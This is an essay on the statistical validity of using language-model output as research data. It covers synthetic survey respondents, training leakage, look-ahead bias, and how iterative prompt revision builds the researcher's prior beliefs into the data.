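# Using the output of generative models as data in empirical research: validity when the data-generating process is hidden

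## Synthetic data from generative models and what researchers cannot see

Synthetic data are data that a generative model produces and a researcher uses in place of, or alongside, observations of the world. Most of these models are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people use for many tasks. Large language models are foundation models that produce text. Economists, political scientists, psychologists and market researchers now analyze the output of such models as data, tabulating it, running regressions on it and reporting standard errors. Whether their results are valid depends on the data-generating process, the mechanism that produces the values in a dataset. Survey researchers can describe this process because they designed much of it. For a language model, hardly anyone outside the developer can describe the process, and even the developer cannot describe it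 fully.

### Four uses

One use of model output is to replace answers from people. The researcher writes a short description of a person (age, income, party and so on), has the model produce the answer such a person might give, and repeats this for many descriptions. Each simulated person is called a synthetic respondent, and a set of them is called a silicon sample. In *Foundation Priors*, Sanjog Misra (2025) cites academic work that simulates survey answers, psychological experiments, political behaviour and reactions to economic interventions. Firms such as NielsenIQ and Kantar have also begun to explore synthetic respondents, and syntheticusers.com sells model-generated survey answers under the slogan "User Research. Without the users."

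In a second use, the texts are real and the model replaces the human reader. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, give the example of a public database with descriptions of more than 400,000 bills from the United States Congress. A political scientist may want to know whether a bill's topic is related to its sponsor's party. Having people read every description and assign a topic is slow and expensive. A language model can do this cheaply, and the researcher then uses its labels in the regression as if an expert had written them. An estimate that treats model output as the real measurement in this way is called a plug-in estimate.

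Researchers also use models to make forecasts or to reconstruct what people believed in the past, such as consumer sentiment from old newspapers. Ludwig and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict, from their descriptions, which of 10,000 bills from 1973 to 2016 passed. The predictions were right for 91.2% of bills in the House and 92.5% in the Senate. But only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so a rule that always predicts failure would be right for 92.6% and 94.0%, slightly more often than GPT-4o. They also found signs that many of the bills were in GPT-4o's training data, a problem known as training leakage.

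Finally, a model can generate whole records. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) describes a modest clinical dataset in which too few patients suffer a certain adverse event to train a good predictor of it. The analyst therefore fits a generator to the real patients, uses it to create artificial patients who have the event, and trains the predictor on the real and artificial patients together. This practice is closer to older statistical work than the other three, because the analyst has the data from which the generator learned its patterns.

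### Estimands, intervals and coverage

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a country's adults favour a carbon tax. That share is the estimand, the real-world quantity the study is meant to measure. The researcher surveys 1,000 adults chosen at random, and 540 favour the tax. The estimate p is 54%, and the textbook formula p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the sample size, gives a 95% confidence interval from 50.9% to 57.1%.

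The 95% figure describes the procedure. If the researcher repeated the survey many times, about 95 in every 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true share. Statisticians call this frequency the coverage. It depends on how the data were collected as well as on the arithmetic, and here every adult had the same chance of selection. If the researcher had instead questioned 1,000 members of a cycling club, the formula would have given an interval just as narrow, but intervals from repeated surveys of the club might miss the national share nearly every time.

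### How a language model produces an answer

The developer first gathers a corpus, a very large collection of text from the web, licensed sources and elsewhere. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model predicts the next token in the corpus well.

After pretraining, a model does little more than continue text, so the developer trains it further. Ludwig and colleagues explain that instruction fine-tuning trains the model to follow requests, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback moves its output towards what human raters prefer. A newer stage rewards correct answers to tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems. These stages matter to a researcher who wants synthetic respondents because they would shift the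 model's answers away from public opinion even if the pretraining corpus were a fair cross-section of it, which no one has reason to expect.

When a user submits a prompt, the service usually adds its own instructions before it. The model then uses the combined text to compute a score z_i for each possible next token i. The software converts these scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where T is a setting called temperature.

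The temperature setting can substantially change the results from the same model and prompt. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30% at a temperature of 1, the same scores give "yes" about 84% at 0.5, and close to 100% as the temperature approaches zero. A researcher who asks the question a thousand times would therefore find that roughly 700, 840 or 1,000 synthetic respondents agree, depending on the temperature. Other settings restrict the draw to the most likely tokens. Reasoning models also generate intermediate text before the answer, and many of them do not let the user set the temperature.

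### Synthetic data before language models

Statistical agencies have worked with synthetic data since the 1990s, but for a different purpose. An agency holds confidential records, such as income or health records, that outside researchers want to analyse. It fits a statistical model to the records, draws artificial records from the model and releases those instead.

Abdel-Azim and colleagues give the classical version, which rests on multiple imputation, a technique first developed for filling in missing values. Let O be the confidential dataset and θ the parameters of the agency's model. The agency does not know θ exactly, so it works out a probability distribution for θ given the data, p(θ | O). It draws one value from that distribution, generates a complete artificial dataset with it, and then does the same again with a fresh draw, up to M datasets in all. Each artificial record z thus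 comes from the distribution

Q(z) = ∫ P_θ(z) p(θ | O) dθ,

where P_θ is the model's distribution for given parameters. Outside researchers run their analysis on each of the M datasets. The spread between the M results reflects how unsure the agency was about θ, and the researchers can carry that uncertainty into their confidence intervals.

Newer releases often use differential privacy, a formal guarantee that adding or removing any one person's record can change the probability of any given output only within fixed limits. The agency meets this guarantee by altering the data, for example by cutting off extreme values and adding noise. Cutting off values biases the results even in large samples, but the agency chose the rule and can study its effects.

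Older synthetic data, which an agency generates from a model of its own records, still need to be used with care. If the model leaves out a relationship that exists in the records, the synthetic data will lack it too, and outside researchers usually see only the synthetic data. But they know which survey or register the data came from, the agency can document the model, and its staff can rerun an analysis on the original records to see how much the results change. With a commercial language model, nobody can identify the source dataset for a particular answer, and the user did not fit the model to any data. Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski therefore argue in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research* that such data rest on fundamentally different assumptions about knowledge from earlier synthetic data, despite the shared name.

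### What developers disclose

Provenance is the documented origin of data, and Misra treats uncertainty about it as a key concern with model output. To document the provenance of a language model's answers, a researcher would need to know the training corpus, the model's architecture, the later tuning, the instructions that the service adds to the prompt, and the exact version that was running. How much of this a researcher can document depends partly on what developers publish.

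The broadest evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores companies on 100 indicators. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), covers the flagship models of 13 companies. The table gives the results most relevant to research use.

| Part of the process | What the 13 companies disclosed | Why a researcher would need it |
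|---|---|---|
| Contents of the corpus | Eight gave nothing on its size, languages or subject areas, and no access to it | To judge whose writing shaped the answers |
| Overlap with test data | None disclosed it | To tell prediction from recall |
| Architecture | Five gave a detailed description | To describe the model that generated the data |
| Training stages and aims | Roughly half disclosed them | To see what later tuning rewarded |
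| Versions | All published a change log; six had no stated protocol for versions | To know which model produced the data |

The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. That drop overstates the change in the companies' behaviour because Wan and colleagues had made the test harder, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged. Some of the decline is real, though, since certain companies withheld facts that they had published earlier. Scores also varied widely. IBM scored 95 and disclosed every item about data and computing, which makes it hard to argue that disclosure is impossible for a business.

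Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep unchanged, are only a partial remedy. They let researchers keep using the same version, but their developers may still not disclose the training corpus. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) ranks the open-weight developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta in the bottom half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases its analysts checked came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

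A service can add standing instructions, called a system prompt, that affect a model's output in ways a user would not guess. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces a passage from the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It contains a notice about export controls and a suspension of access to certain models. These events happened after the model's training data ends, so the notice is the model's only source of information about them. If a researcher asked for opinions on export controls through that service, the model would be responding to the notice as well as the question, but the notice would not appear in the researcher's own prompt.

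The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and the authorities have been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes the form for this summary, which aims at "a common minimal baseline". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, officials limited the detail after weighing disclosure against trade secrets, and providers need only report the size of the data within broad ranges.

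Compliance began slowly, and Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries after an exhaustive search in January 2026. The list in *GPAI Training Transparency*, by the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, has since grown to 80, with summaries still missing for 46 models. The group grades each summary from A+ to F. Small European projects such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus receive the top grades, while no model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scores above C+ for either transparency or usefulness.

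OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what a C+ document contains. OpenAI puts the text at "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three bands. The blogger Kieran Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, points out that a small open model with 3 billion parameters falls into the same band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and that nobody audits the entries. The only dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Under the heading for the most relevant domain names, it lists only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. OpenAI says that part of the training data came from its own earlier models, including GPT-5.6, so some of what a researcher collects from GPT-6 Astra derives from older synthetic text. It also says that the disclosures cover all later releases in the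 model's lifecycle, so researchers cannot use the document to distinguish one release from the next.

Other companies' summaries have similar gaps. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers cite Common Crawl without giving the version, although the archive changes with every collection. Without the version, a researcher cannot check whether a given questionnaire or news story was in the corpus. The summaries occasionally include useful details. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists Korean among the languages with comparatively low volumes of data, which is a reason for caution when simulating Korean respondents.

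### Inference with a black box

Ludwig and colleagues start from the way econometricians normally justify a method, which is to state assumptions about the process that generated the data, combine them with an understanding of what the procedure computes, and derive how the estimate will behave. For example, the 95% coverage of the interval in the carbon-tax survey follows from the assumption of random selection. Ludwig and colleagues consider this approach intractable at present for language models, because the models have billions of parameters, their training data are proprietary, and their algorithms are hard to describe formally.

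Even when developers release a model's weights, data and training code, as the Swiss consortium behind Apertus did, researchers cannot yet work out from those files how the model's errors will be distributed on a new task. Researchers can search the Apertus corpus, and better disclosure of other models would help with provenance, but it would not make their errors predictable.

Ludwig and colleagues argue that a language model's high score on one task does not show that it can do related tasks, whereas a person who does well in a chemistry examination can usually handle related chemistry. The results that developers publish on hundreds of standard tasks therefore cannot stand in for a theory. One model could reliably compute (9/5)x + 32, the formula that turns Celsius into Fahrenheit, but failed on (7/5)x + 31. In another study, researchers trained a model on 12.6 million New York taxi rides.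 It predicted the next turn very accurately, yet the street map implicit in its predictions bore no resemblance to Manhattan. Models have improved a great deal since these experiments, and particular failures like these date quickly. The argument still holds because researchers need to know what errors a model makes on their own task, and they cannot learn this from a high score on another one.

They instead treat the model as a black box and look for conditions under which its output is usable regardless of how it works inside. They write the model as a function m(σ; t), which returns a response to the prompt σ after training on the dataset t. Tuning, sampling settings and prompting strategy are all part of m, and the researcher need not know its form. For prediction, the training data t must not overlap with the researcher's test cases in a way that makes the model look more accurate than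 it is. For measurement, such as assigning topic labels, using the output in place of careful human measurement is valid in general only if the two match in every case. Since no one can presume that, they require a validation sample, a small set of cases for which the researcher has both the model's output and the real measurement. They also class simulated subjects as a measurement problem, so synthetic respondents can add to a sample of human answers but cannot fully replace it.

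This approach is attractive because it does not become obsolete when developers change their methods. There are also grounds for holding models to a stricter standard than human respondents, even though both are black boxes. A pollster cannot write down how a voter arrives at an opinion, but does not have to, because random selection ties the answers to the population however the respondents formed them. A silicon sample involves no selection of adults from the country, so the pollster's justification does not apply to it.

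In symbols, let P be the distribution of answers in the real population and Q the distribution that the model produces under a given prompt and settings. The estimand is a feature of P, written β(P), such as the share who favour the tax. Samples from Q are informative about β(Q). The two are related by

β(P) = β(Q) + [β(P) − β(Q)],

and the term in brackets is the real–synthetic gap. Draws from Q, however many, do not determine it. A model that returns "yes" 70% of the time is compatible with a country where 70% of adults favour the tax and equally with one where 40% do. A statistical agency has a link between the two distributions, because it fits Q to records drawn from P. The user of a language model has to supply one: an assumption about the size of the gap, or real answers from some of the people in question.

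## When the model has already seen the data it is tested on

Researchers can check a model by having it predict outcomes they already know, such as past inflation or whether old bills passed, and counting the errors. The count is misleading if those cases were in the model's training data, because the model may reproduce the answer instead of predicting it. This overlap between the training data and the researcher's sample is called training leakage.

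Suppose a model is right on 95% of the cases it saw in training and on 70% of new ones. If 40% of the test cases were in the training data, measured accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. Future cases cannot have been in the training data, so accuracy on them is 70%. A larger test set with the same mixture would narrow the confidence interval around 80% without bringing the estimate closer to 70%.

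### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig and colleagues work out when a test of this kind gives the right answer. Let r be a text, such as the description of a bill, Y_r the outcome (whether the bill passed) and m(r) the model's prediction. In this example, the loss ℓ(Y_r, m(r)) is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. D_r is 1 if the researcher collected the text and 0 otherwise. T_r is 1 if the text was in the training data and 0 otherwise. The researcher usually cannot observe t_r, the value that T_r actually took.

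Q is the joint distribution of all the D_r and T_r. It describes how the researcher draws the sample and also how uncertain the researcher is about the training data. Under Q, let q(t_r) be the probability that T_r has the value t_r, and let q(t_r | D_r = 1) be the same probability given that the researcher collected the text. Apart from sampling error, the average loss in the sample equals the average loss in the population of interest if and only if

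E_Q[ Σ_r D_r × ( q(t_r | D_r = 1) / q(t_r) − 1 ) × ℓ(Y_r, m(r)) ] = 0,

where Σ_r adds up over all relevant texts and E_Q is the expected value under Q. The result assumes that texts enter the datasets independently of one another, and that the expected size of the researcher's sample does not depend on what the developer trained on.

The ratio measures how much the researcher's sample over-represents texts the model has seen. Suppose 10% of all bills were in the training data, but 40% of the bills in the sample were, because the researcher and the developer used the same popular website. The ratio is then 0.4/0.1 = 4 for a bill the model has seen and 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 for one it has not. With the error rates from the first example, 5% for seen bills and 30% for unseen ones, the expression comes to 0.1 × (4 − 1) × 0.05 + 0.9 × (2/3 − 1) × 0.30 = −0.075 per bill collected. The measured error rate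 of 20% is therefore 7.5 points below the rate over all bills, which is 27.5%.

Ludwig and colleagues compare this to omitted-variable bias. A regression of wages on schooling that leaves out ability will overstate the effect of schooling if more able people stay in school longer and would earn more anyway. With a language model, the omitted variable is T_r, whether a text was in the training data. It causes bias when it is related to both the researcher's choice of texts and the model's accuracy. If either relationship is absent, the condition holds. But the researcher cannot control for T_r as a labour economist might control for a test score, because developers do not disclose it.

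### Bills and headlines

Ludwig and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict whether 10,000 Congressional bills would pass, then looked for leakage in those bills. The model's high accuracy is weak evidence for or against leakage, since always predicting failure would have scored slightly better, and GPT-4o identified only about a fifth of the bills that passed.

In a second, more telling test, GPT-4o had to complete each bill's description from the first half. It reproduced the rest word for word for 344 descriptions (3.4%). In the same test on 10,000 news headlines from 2019 about publicly traded companies, it completed 60 exactly (0.6%). These shares are small, and legislative and financial prose is formulaic enough that guessing would get some endings right. But some of the matches are hard to attribute to guessing, such as a headline reporting that the broker Piper Jaffray had raised its price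 target for Activision Blizzard to 62.

The counts are a minimum, because a model can benefit from a text it cannot recite. The completions are good evidence that GPT-4o had seen many of the bill descriptions, but they do not show how many of the outcomes it had seen, because a description does not state whether the bill passed.

### Look-ahead bias

A model can also have information about an outcome without having seen the text in the researcher's sample. Economists use the term look-ahead bias for the result when information from after the date of a forecast influences the forecast. Ludwig and colleagues cite a case from Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa (2024), who asked Llama 2 to predict future risks based on transcripts of company earnings calls from September to November 2019. The model mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases. Gao, Jiang and Yan explain in *Detecting Lookahead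 Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) that the training data often contain both a piece of news and later articles about how the market reacted, so the model learns the two together.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that look-ahead bias is a more fundamental problem than overlap between particular texts. They suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. Extracting company names from a document passes this test. Rating the mood of a 2007 article about house prices does not, because a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash may rate it as gloomier than a reader in 2007 would have. Look-ahead bias can therefore affect text labelling as well as forecasting.

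To measure how much economic data GPT-4o had memorised, Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave it only the name of a series and a date, and asked for the value. They also showed it undated front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked when each had appeared. OpenAI states that the training data for this version end in October 2023.

| What GPT-4o had to supply | Before October 2023 | From October 2023 |
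|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| GDP growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Month and year of headlines | 90% right | 21% right |

The later figures cover only 17 months for unemployment and six quarters for GDP, but the S&P 500 comparison covers nearly 300 later trading days and leaves little doubt.

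Recall varies between models and between series, so a researcher cannot rely on a test of a different model or series. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave accurate values for inflation and unemployment but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP growth. Its GDP figures mixed the first published estimate with later revisions, even when they asked for the first estimate only. They also found suggestive evidence that values from the following quarter influenced its answers. Such a model is a poor source of historical data, and it is equally unsuitable as a stand-in for a forecaster of the time, who could not have known the revisions.

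Lopez-Lira and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. The researcher wants the forecast that the same model would have made if its training data had ended on the forecast date, but only has access to the model trained on everything. If that model's forecast is right, it may have reasoned well or remembered the outcome. If the forecast is wrong, the model may have lacked skill or imitated the mistaken beliefs of the period. They conclude that, without further assumptions, the researcher can learn nothing from such forecasts about the one they want. This is a worst-case result. Showing that a model has no memory of the outcomes in question would supply a further assumption, though Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a failed attempt to elicit a memory does not prove there is none.

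### Instructions to ignore the future

Many studies try to deal with the problem by telling the model in the prompt to use only information available before a certain date. When Ludwig and colleagues added such an instruction, GPT-4o still completed 330 of the bill descriptions exactly, compared with 344 without it. The number of headlines it completed exactly rose from 60 to 73.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in a given quarter had exceeded 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later quarters within its training data. Accuracy fell to 40% after the training data ended, but that figure comes from at most six quarters. The near-perfect accuracy after 2010 is therefore better evidence that the instruction failed.

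Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested newer models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy. The questions were multiple choice, and each candidate value appeared in two options, one claiming prior knowledge of the outcome and the other offering it as a prediction. They left out numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value, and weighted each kind of interest-rate decision equally, so guessing would score about 27%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 76%. They then added an instruction to assume that the date was just before the month in question. GPT-5 now claimed prior knowledge in 1% of its answers, down from 39%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. For example, when told that it was the last day of 2020, GPT-5 gave Intel's share price at the end of January 2021 as a prediction rather than as prior knowledge,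 and its answer of 55.51 was exactly right.

Asking the model what it knows and keeping only the cases it says it does not know does not help much. GPT-5 was right on 75% of the facts it said it did not know from the period its training covered, compared with 33% for later facts. The filter worked better for GPT-4o, where the figures were 37% and 32%. Stronger models remember more, so the filter is likely to work worst on the newest models.

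Some researchers try to remove the knowledge by further training. Lopez-Lira and colleagues object that one cannot tell from a model's outputs whether the training removed a fact or only stopped the model from producing it.

### Masking names and dates

Masking means removing the names, dates and other details that would let a model identify the case. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked companies, numbers, places and dates in chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it gave the right quarter and year 93% of the time. These are some of the most written-about companies, so the rates for small firms may be much lower. But GPT-4o also recognised a 2018 call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen from little more than remarks about backlogs and a large order.

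Economic data are just as hard to disguise. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) describes an audit in which OpenAI's gpt-6-luna received undated snapshots of prices, policy settings and headlines for 147 months. It named the exact month in 81% of queries and was within one month of the correct date for 99% of the months.

Recognising the month does not necessarily spoil the result. In the same study, gpt-6-luna's memory of consumer confidence was wrong for some months. If the simulated consumers built on the model had been repeating that memory, they would have reproduced its errors, but the researchers found no sign that they did. This check is more informative than asking whether a model can identify a masked text, because it looks for an effect on the output that the researcher wants to use.

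Masking also changes the task. Lopez-Lira and colleagues report that an earlier study of stock-return forecasts by Glasserman and Lin found that a model did better with anonymised headlines than with the originals, even within the model's training period. One explanation is that general knowledge about a well-known company interferes with the model's assessment of the news. For some texts, it is also unclear what to mask. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of a bill's description, where the subject matter that identifies the bill is also what the prediction is supposed to use.

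### Stated cutoff dates

Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end. If the date is right, a researcher can avoid leakage by testing only on later cases, but for closed models nobody outside the company can check it. When Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) set out to evaluate GPT-4 Turbo's inflation forecasts in *ChatMacro*, they found that OpenAI's own pages had given two cutoffs for the model, April 2023 and December 2023. A researcher who relied on the April date would treat the summer of 2023 as safe for testing, but if the December date is right, the training data include those months.

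Most measured errors in stated training cutoffs are harmless because the stated date is too late. Researchers who trusted it would have discarded usable data but would not have let in contaminated data. Qian and colleagues estimated the last quarter in which each model did clearly better than guessing. For GPT-5 this matched the stated cutoff. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B it was the second quarter of 2021, two and a half years before the stated date. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched OLMo-2's published training corpus for statements and minutes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. The last match dated from November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff.

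This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only a handful of models, and Qian and colleagues warn against treating their test as proof that a model is free of leakage. A model that performs close to chance on average may still remember a few cases well. Closed models may also change after release. Ludwig and colleagues, for example, cite an estimate that users may have exposed 263 benchmarks to OpenAI by submitting them through its chat and programming interfaces. A service can also supply facts from after the cutoff through its system prompt, as Anthropic's does for Claude Opus 5. A stated cutoff is therefore at best a reason to start the test period some months after it.

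### Cases the model cannot have seen

Ludwig and colleagues recommend designs that guarantee the no-leakage condition. The simplest is to download an open-weight model and test it only on documents published after its release. T_r is certain to be 0 for these documents, so collecting them cannot change its probability, and the ratio in the condition is 1. *HouseholdBench* (2026), a test of how well models predict household economic behaviour, applies a similar idea to a range of models by holding out all data released after 16 February 2026.

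This design is weak because recent data are scarce. With 30 new cases and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 16 points either way, so the result can't show whether an accuracy of 80% on old cases comes from leakage. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore reject the common practice of reporting results for the training period with a small later sample as a robustness check. If the later sample is big enough to be informative, it should be the main analysis.

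With a closed model, researchers can record the forecast before the outcome exists. *ChatMacro* asked GPT-4 Turbo for inflation forecasts every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, and *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects forecasts of economic indicators before their official release. Alam and colleagues compared their live forecasts with forecasts the same model made for past dates when told to ignore later information. The forecasts for past dates tracked inflation closely until April 2023 and then drifted away from it. The live forecasts were inaccurate and hardly responded to changes in inflation.

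That contrast probably overstates the effect of leakage. The prompt contained no recent data, so in the live period the model was forecasting with information at least a year out of date, a handicap no professional forecaster has. A fairer comparison would give the model the latest figures in both exercises.

### Models trained on dated text

Historians and others who need decades of data cannot wait for new outcomes. They can instead use a model trained only on text from before the period they study. ChronoGPT, for example, is a family of models with a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. *NoLBERT* (2025) describes a model trained on text from 1976 to 1995. This range also guards against lookback bias, the paper's term for confusing older meanings with current ones. "Running a program", for instance, meant organising an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by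 the end of the century.

These models can be used to measure look-ahead bias. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares stock-return predictions from models trained only on text from earlier years with predictions from the latest version in the same family, which was also trained on text about what happened afterwards. For one model, the later text raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 3.20 to 3.65. The gain is spurious because no investor could have had the later version at the time, but most of the measured performance remained without the later text.

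Dated models are small, though, and those that Qian and colleagues tried had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. These models answered questions about economic facts from before their cutoffs no better than questions about later facts, and their accuracy was close to chance on both. Dated models may still be adequate for simpler work, since ChronoGPT's developers report that it predicts next-day returns about as well as a much larger Llama model.

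Models whose training data ends at a known date also provide a baseline for judging larger models. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only the date of a quarter and asked whether American GDP growth had been above or below 2%. They scored the answers by how often a model ranked a high-growth quarter above a low-growth one, so guessing would score 0.5. A ChronoGPT version whose training ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on the years from 2012 to 2024, which it could not have known about. Apparently some general association between dates and growth is enough to beat chance. A researcher who took 0.5 as the baseline would have wrongly concluded that the model remembered the data.

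Six of seven modern open models still showed signs of memory when compared with the proper baseline, a set of ChronoGPT versions that had each seen only earlier years. But when Arunkumar and colleagues used the models' readings of Federal Reserve documents as one input to a GDP forecast, they could not detect a benefit from this memory. The estimated gains were a few percent of the forecast error, and the test could reliably detect only gains of about 9% or more. So memory of the outcomes is easier to establish than its effect on a particular result, which may be small when the model's output is one input among many.

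### Confidential documents and random samples

Documents that were never public cannot have been in the training data. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of case notes that a researcher uses to predict whether a defendant is released before trial. The researcher has to be sure that nobody posted the notes or sent them to a commercial service. Using private documents also doesn't prevent the broader kind of look-ahead bias. If the press reported what happened to a defendant, a model could use that information even if the notes were not in its training data.

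A random sample from a known corpus also satisfies the condition. Suppose a researcher has every economics paper published between 2000 and 2020 and wants to predict citations from abstracts. If a random number generator picks the test papers, their selection is unrelated to what the developer trained the model on, just as random assignment in a clinical trial is unrelated to the patients' health.

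Random sampling makes the sample representative of the whole corpus, including the part that the model has memorised. It therefore suits questions about a fixed historical collection but does not protect a researcher who wants to forecast. In the earlier example with bills, a random sample would give an accuracy of 72.5%, which is correct for the full set of bills but too high for next year's, where accuracy is 70%. If half of all bills had been in the training data, the random sample would give 82.5%, and accuracy on next year's bills would still be 70%.

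### Published experiments

The same problem arises when researchers simulate people. They often defend synthetic respondents by rerunning a famous experiment with a model and showing that it gives the published result. In the Allais paradox, for instance, most people choose between lotteries in a way that contradicts the standard theory of rational choice. Textbooks have described this pattern for decades. A model that reproduces it may have learned something general about how people treat risk or may be repeating the textbooks, and its answers look the same either way.

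Leakage can make the real–synthetic gap nearly zero for a published experiment while leaving it large for a new one. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that the useful question is whether models can simulate behaviour in entirely new designs. Changing the names and amounts in an old experiment is unlikely to make it new to a model, because models easily recognise masked material. Researchers need human results that were not public when the developer trained the model. The same applies to any old survey questions they use to estimate the model's likely error on a new question.

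Ludwig and colleagues extend the point to models that propose research ideas. Economists have long used the distance between a person's home and the nearest college to estimate the effect of education on earnings, because distance influences who attends college. If a model suggests this strategy when asked how to estimate that effect, it may only be repeating the literature. A researcher who counted the suggestion as a success would then overestimate the model's ability to find a strategy for a question nobody has studied.

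## How the choice of prompt and model shapes the data

Researchers who generate synthetic data rarely keep their first prompt. They look at the output, change the wording and try again. Misra models this process formally and argues that it puts the researcher's beliefs into the data.

### Rewriting the prompt until the data look right

Suppose a researcher wants a model to generate ice-cream sales for Chicago. Before writing a prompt, the researcher already expects sales to be higher in summer than in winter. Misra expresses this expectation as a probability distribution. Let θ be the quantity of interest, such as the difference between summer and winter sales. Let π(θ) be the researcher's prior belief about θ, and L(D | θ) the probability of seeing dataset D for a given θ. The data that the researcher expects, D_a, then have the distribution

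π(D_a) = ∫ L(D_a | θ) π(θ) dθ.

The integral averages over all values of θ and gives more weight to those the researcher finds plausible. The firmer the researcher's beliefs about θ, the narrower the range of datasets they expect.

The researcher now writes a prompt q, obtains synthetic data D_s(q) and compares them with the expectation. Misra writes the discrepancy as κ(π(D_a) ‖ D_s(q)), where κ can be any measure of distance, such as the gap between two averages. In practice it may be no more than a glance at a table. If the discrepancy is large, the researcher rewrites the prompt to reduce it and tries again, stopping at the first attempt t for which

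κ(π(D_a) ‖ D_s(q_t)) < τ,

where τ is the discrepancy the researcher will tolerate. Misra also allows for researchers who stop when further rewriting makes little difference, or after a fixed number of attempts. In every case the final prompt depends on π(θ), the belief that the data were supposed to inform. Misra calls this epistemic circularity.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher writes 20 reasonable prompts for the carbon-tax question. The share of synthetic respondents who favour the tax ranges from 41% to 79% across the prompts, in steps of two points. The true share is 54%. A researcher who expects 45% and keeps the closest result will report 45%, while a colleague who expects 65% will report 65% from the same model and the same prompts. They need not try all 20. If the first researcher accepts any result within three points of 45%, three of the prompts will do (those giving 43%,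 45% and 47%), and trying prompts in random order will turn up one of them after about five attempts on average.

For any expectation between 40% and 80%, one of the 20 prompts gives a result within a point of it. A researcher can therefore find a match whether or not the expectation is right, so the match is no evidence for it. Someone who happened to expect 54% would report 53% or 55%, which is nearly correct, but would have learned nothing from the model. If researchers instead picked a prompt at random, their results would average 60% whatever they expected.

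The model still limits what a researcher can obtain. Someone who expects 95% will get no higher than 79%. The researchers also matched only one number, so other features, such as the difference between young and old respondents, still come from the model. Misra therefore regards the final dataset as a mixture of the model's information and the researcher's beliefs, and proposes using it as a prior instead of as observations.

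### Survey design, pilot studies and p-hacking

Survey researchers also make subjective choices when they word questions, draw samples and specify statistical models. Misra accepts this but replies that researchers who prompt a model throw away data that disagree with their expectations. Researchers would not tolerate this with human answers. Misra compares it to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant.

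This reply has to account for pilot studies, which researchers also use to see whether a design delivers the kind of data they need. Misra grants the similarity and says only that the research community accepts pilots. A better reason to treat them differently is that, after a pilot, the researcher gives the revised questionnaire to new people, whose answers can still contradict the expectation. After revising a prompt, the researcher uses it to draw again from the same model, and a large new sample will look much like the trial sample that led to the choice of prompt.

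Trying different prompts until one produces the desired result is similar to p-hacking, but it gives a researcher more options. A p-hacker usually has one dataset and a limited number of ways to analyse it. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), who introduce the term "LLM hacking" in *Large Language Model Hacking*, point out that the choice of model and prompt changes the data themselves, and that the researcher can still p-hack the analysis afterwards. A researcher may also change the prompt in good faith, believing that an implausible result means the prompt was faulty.

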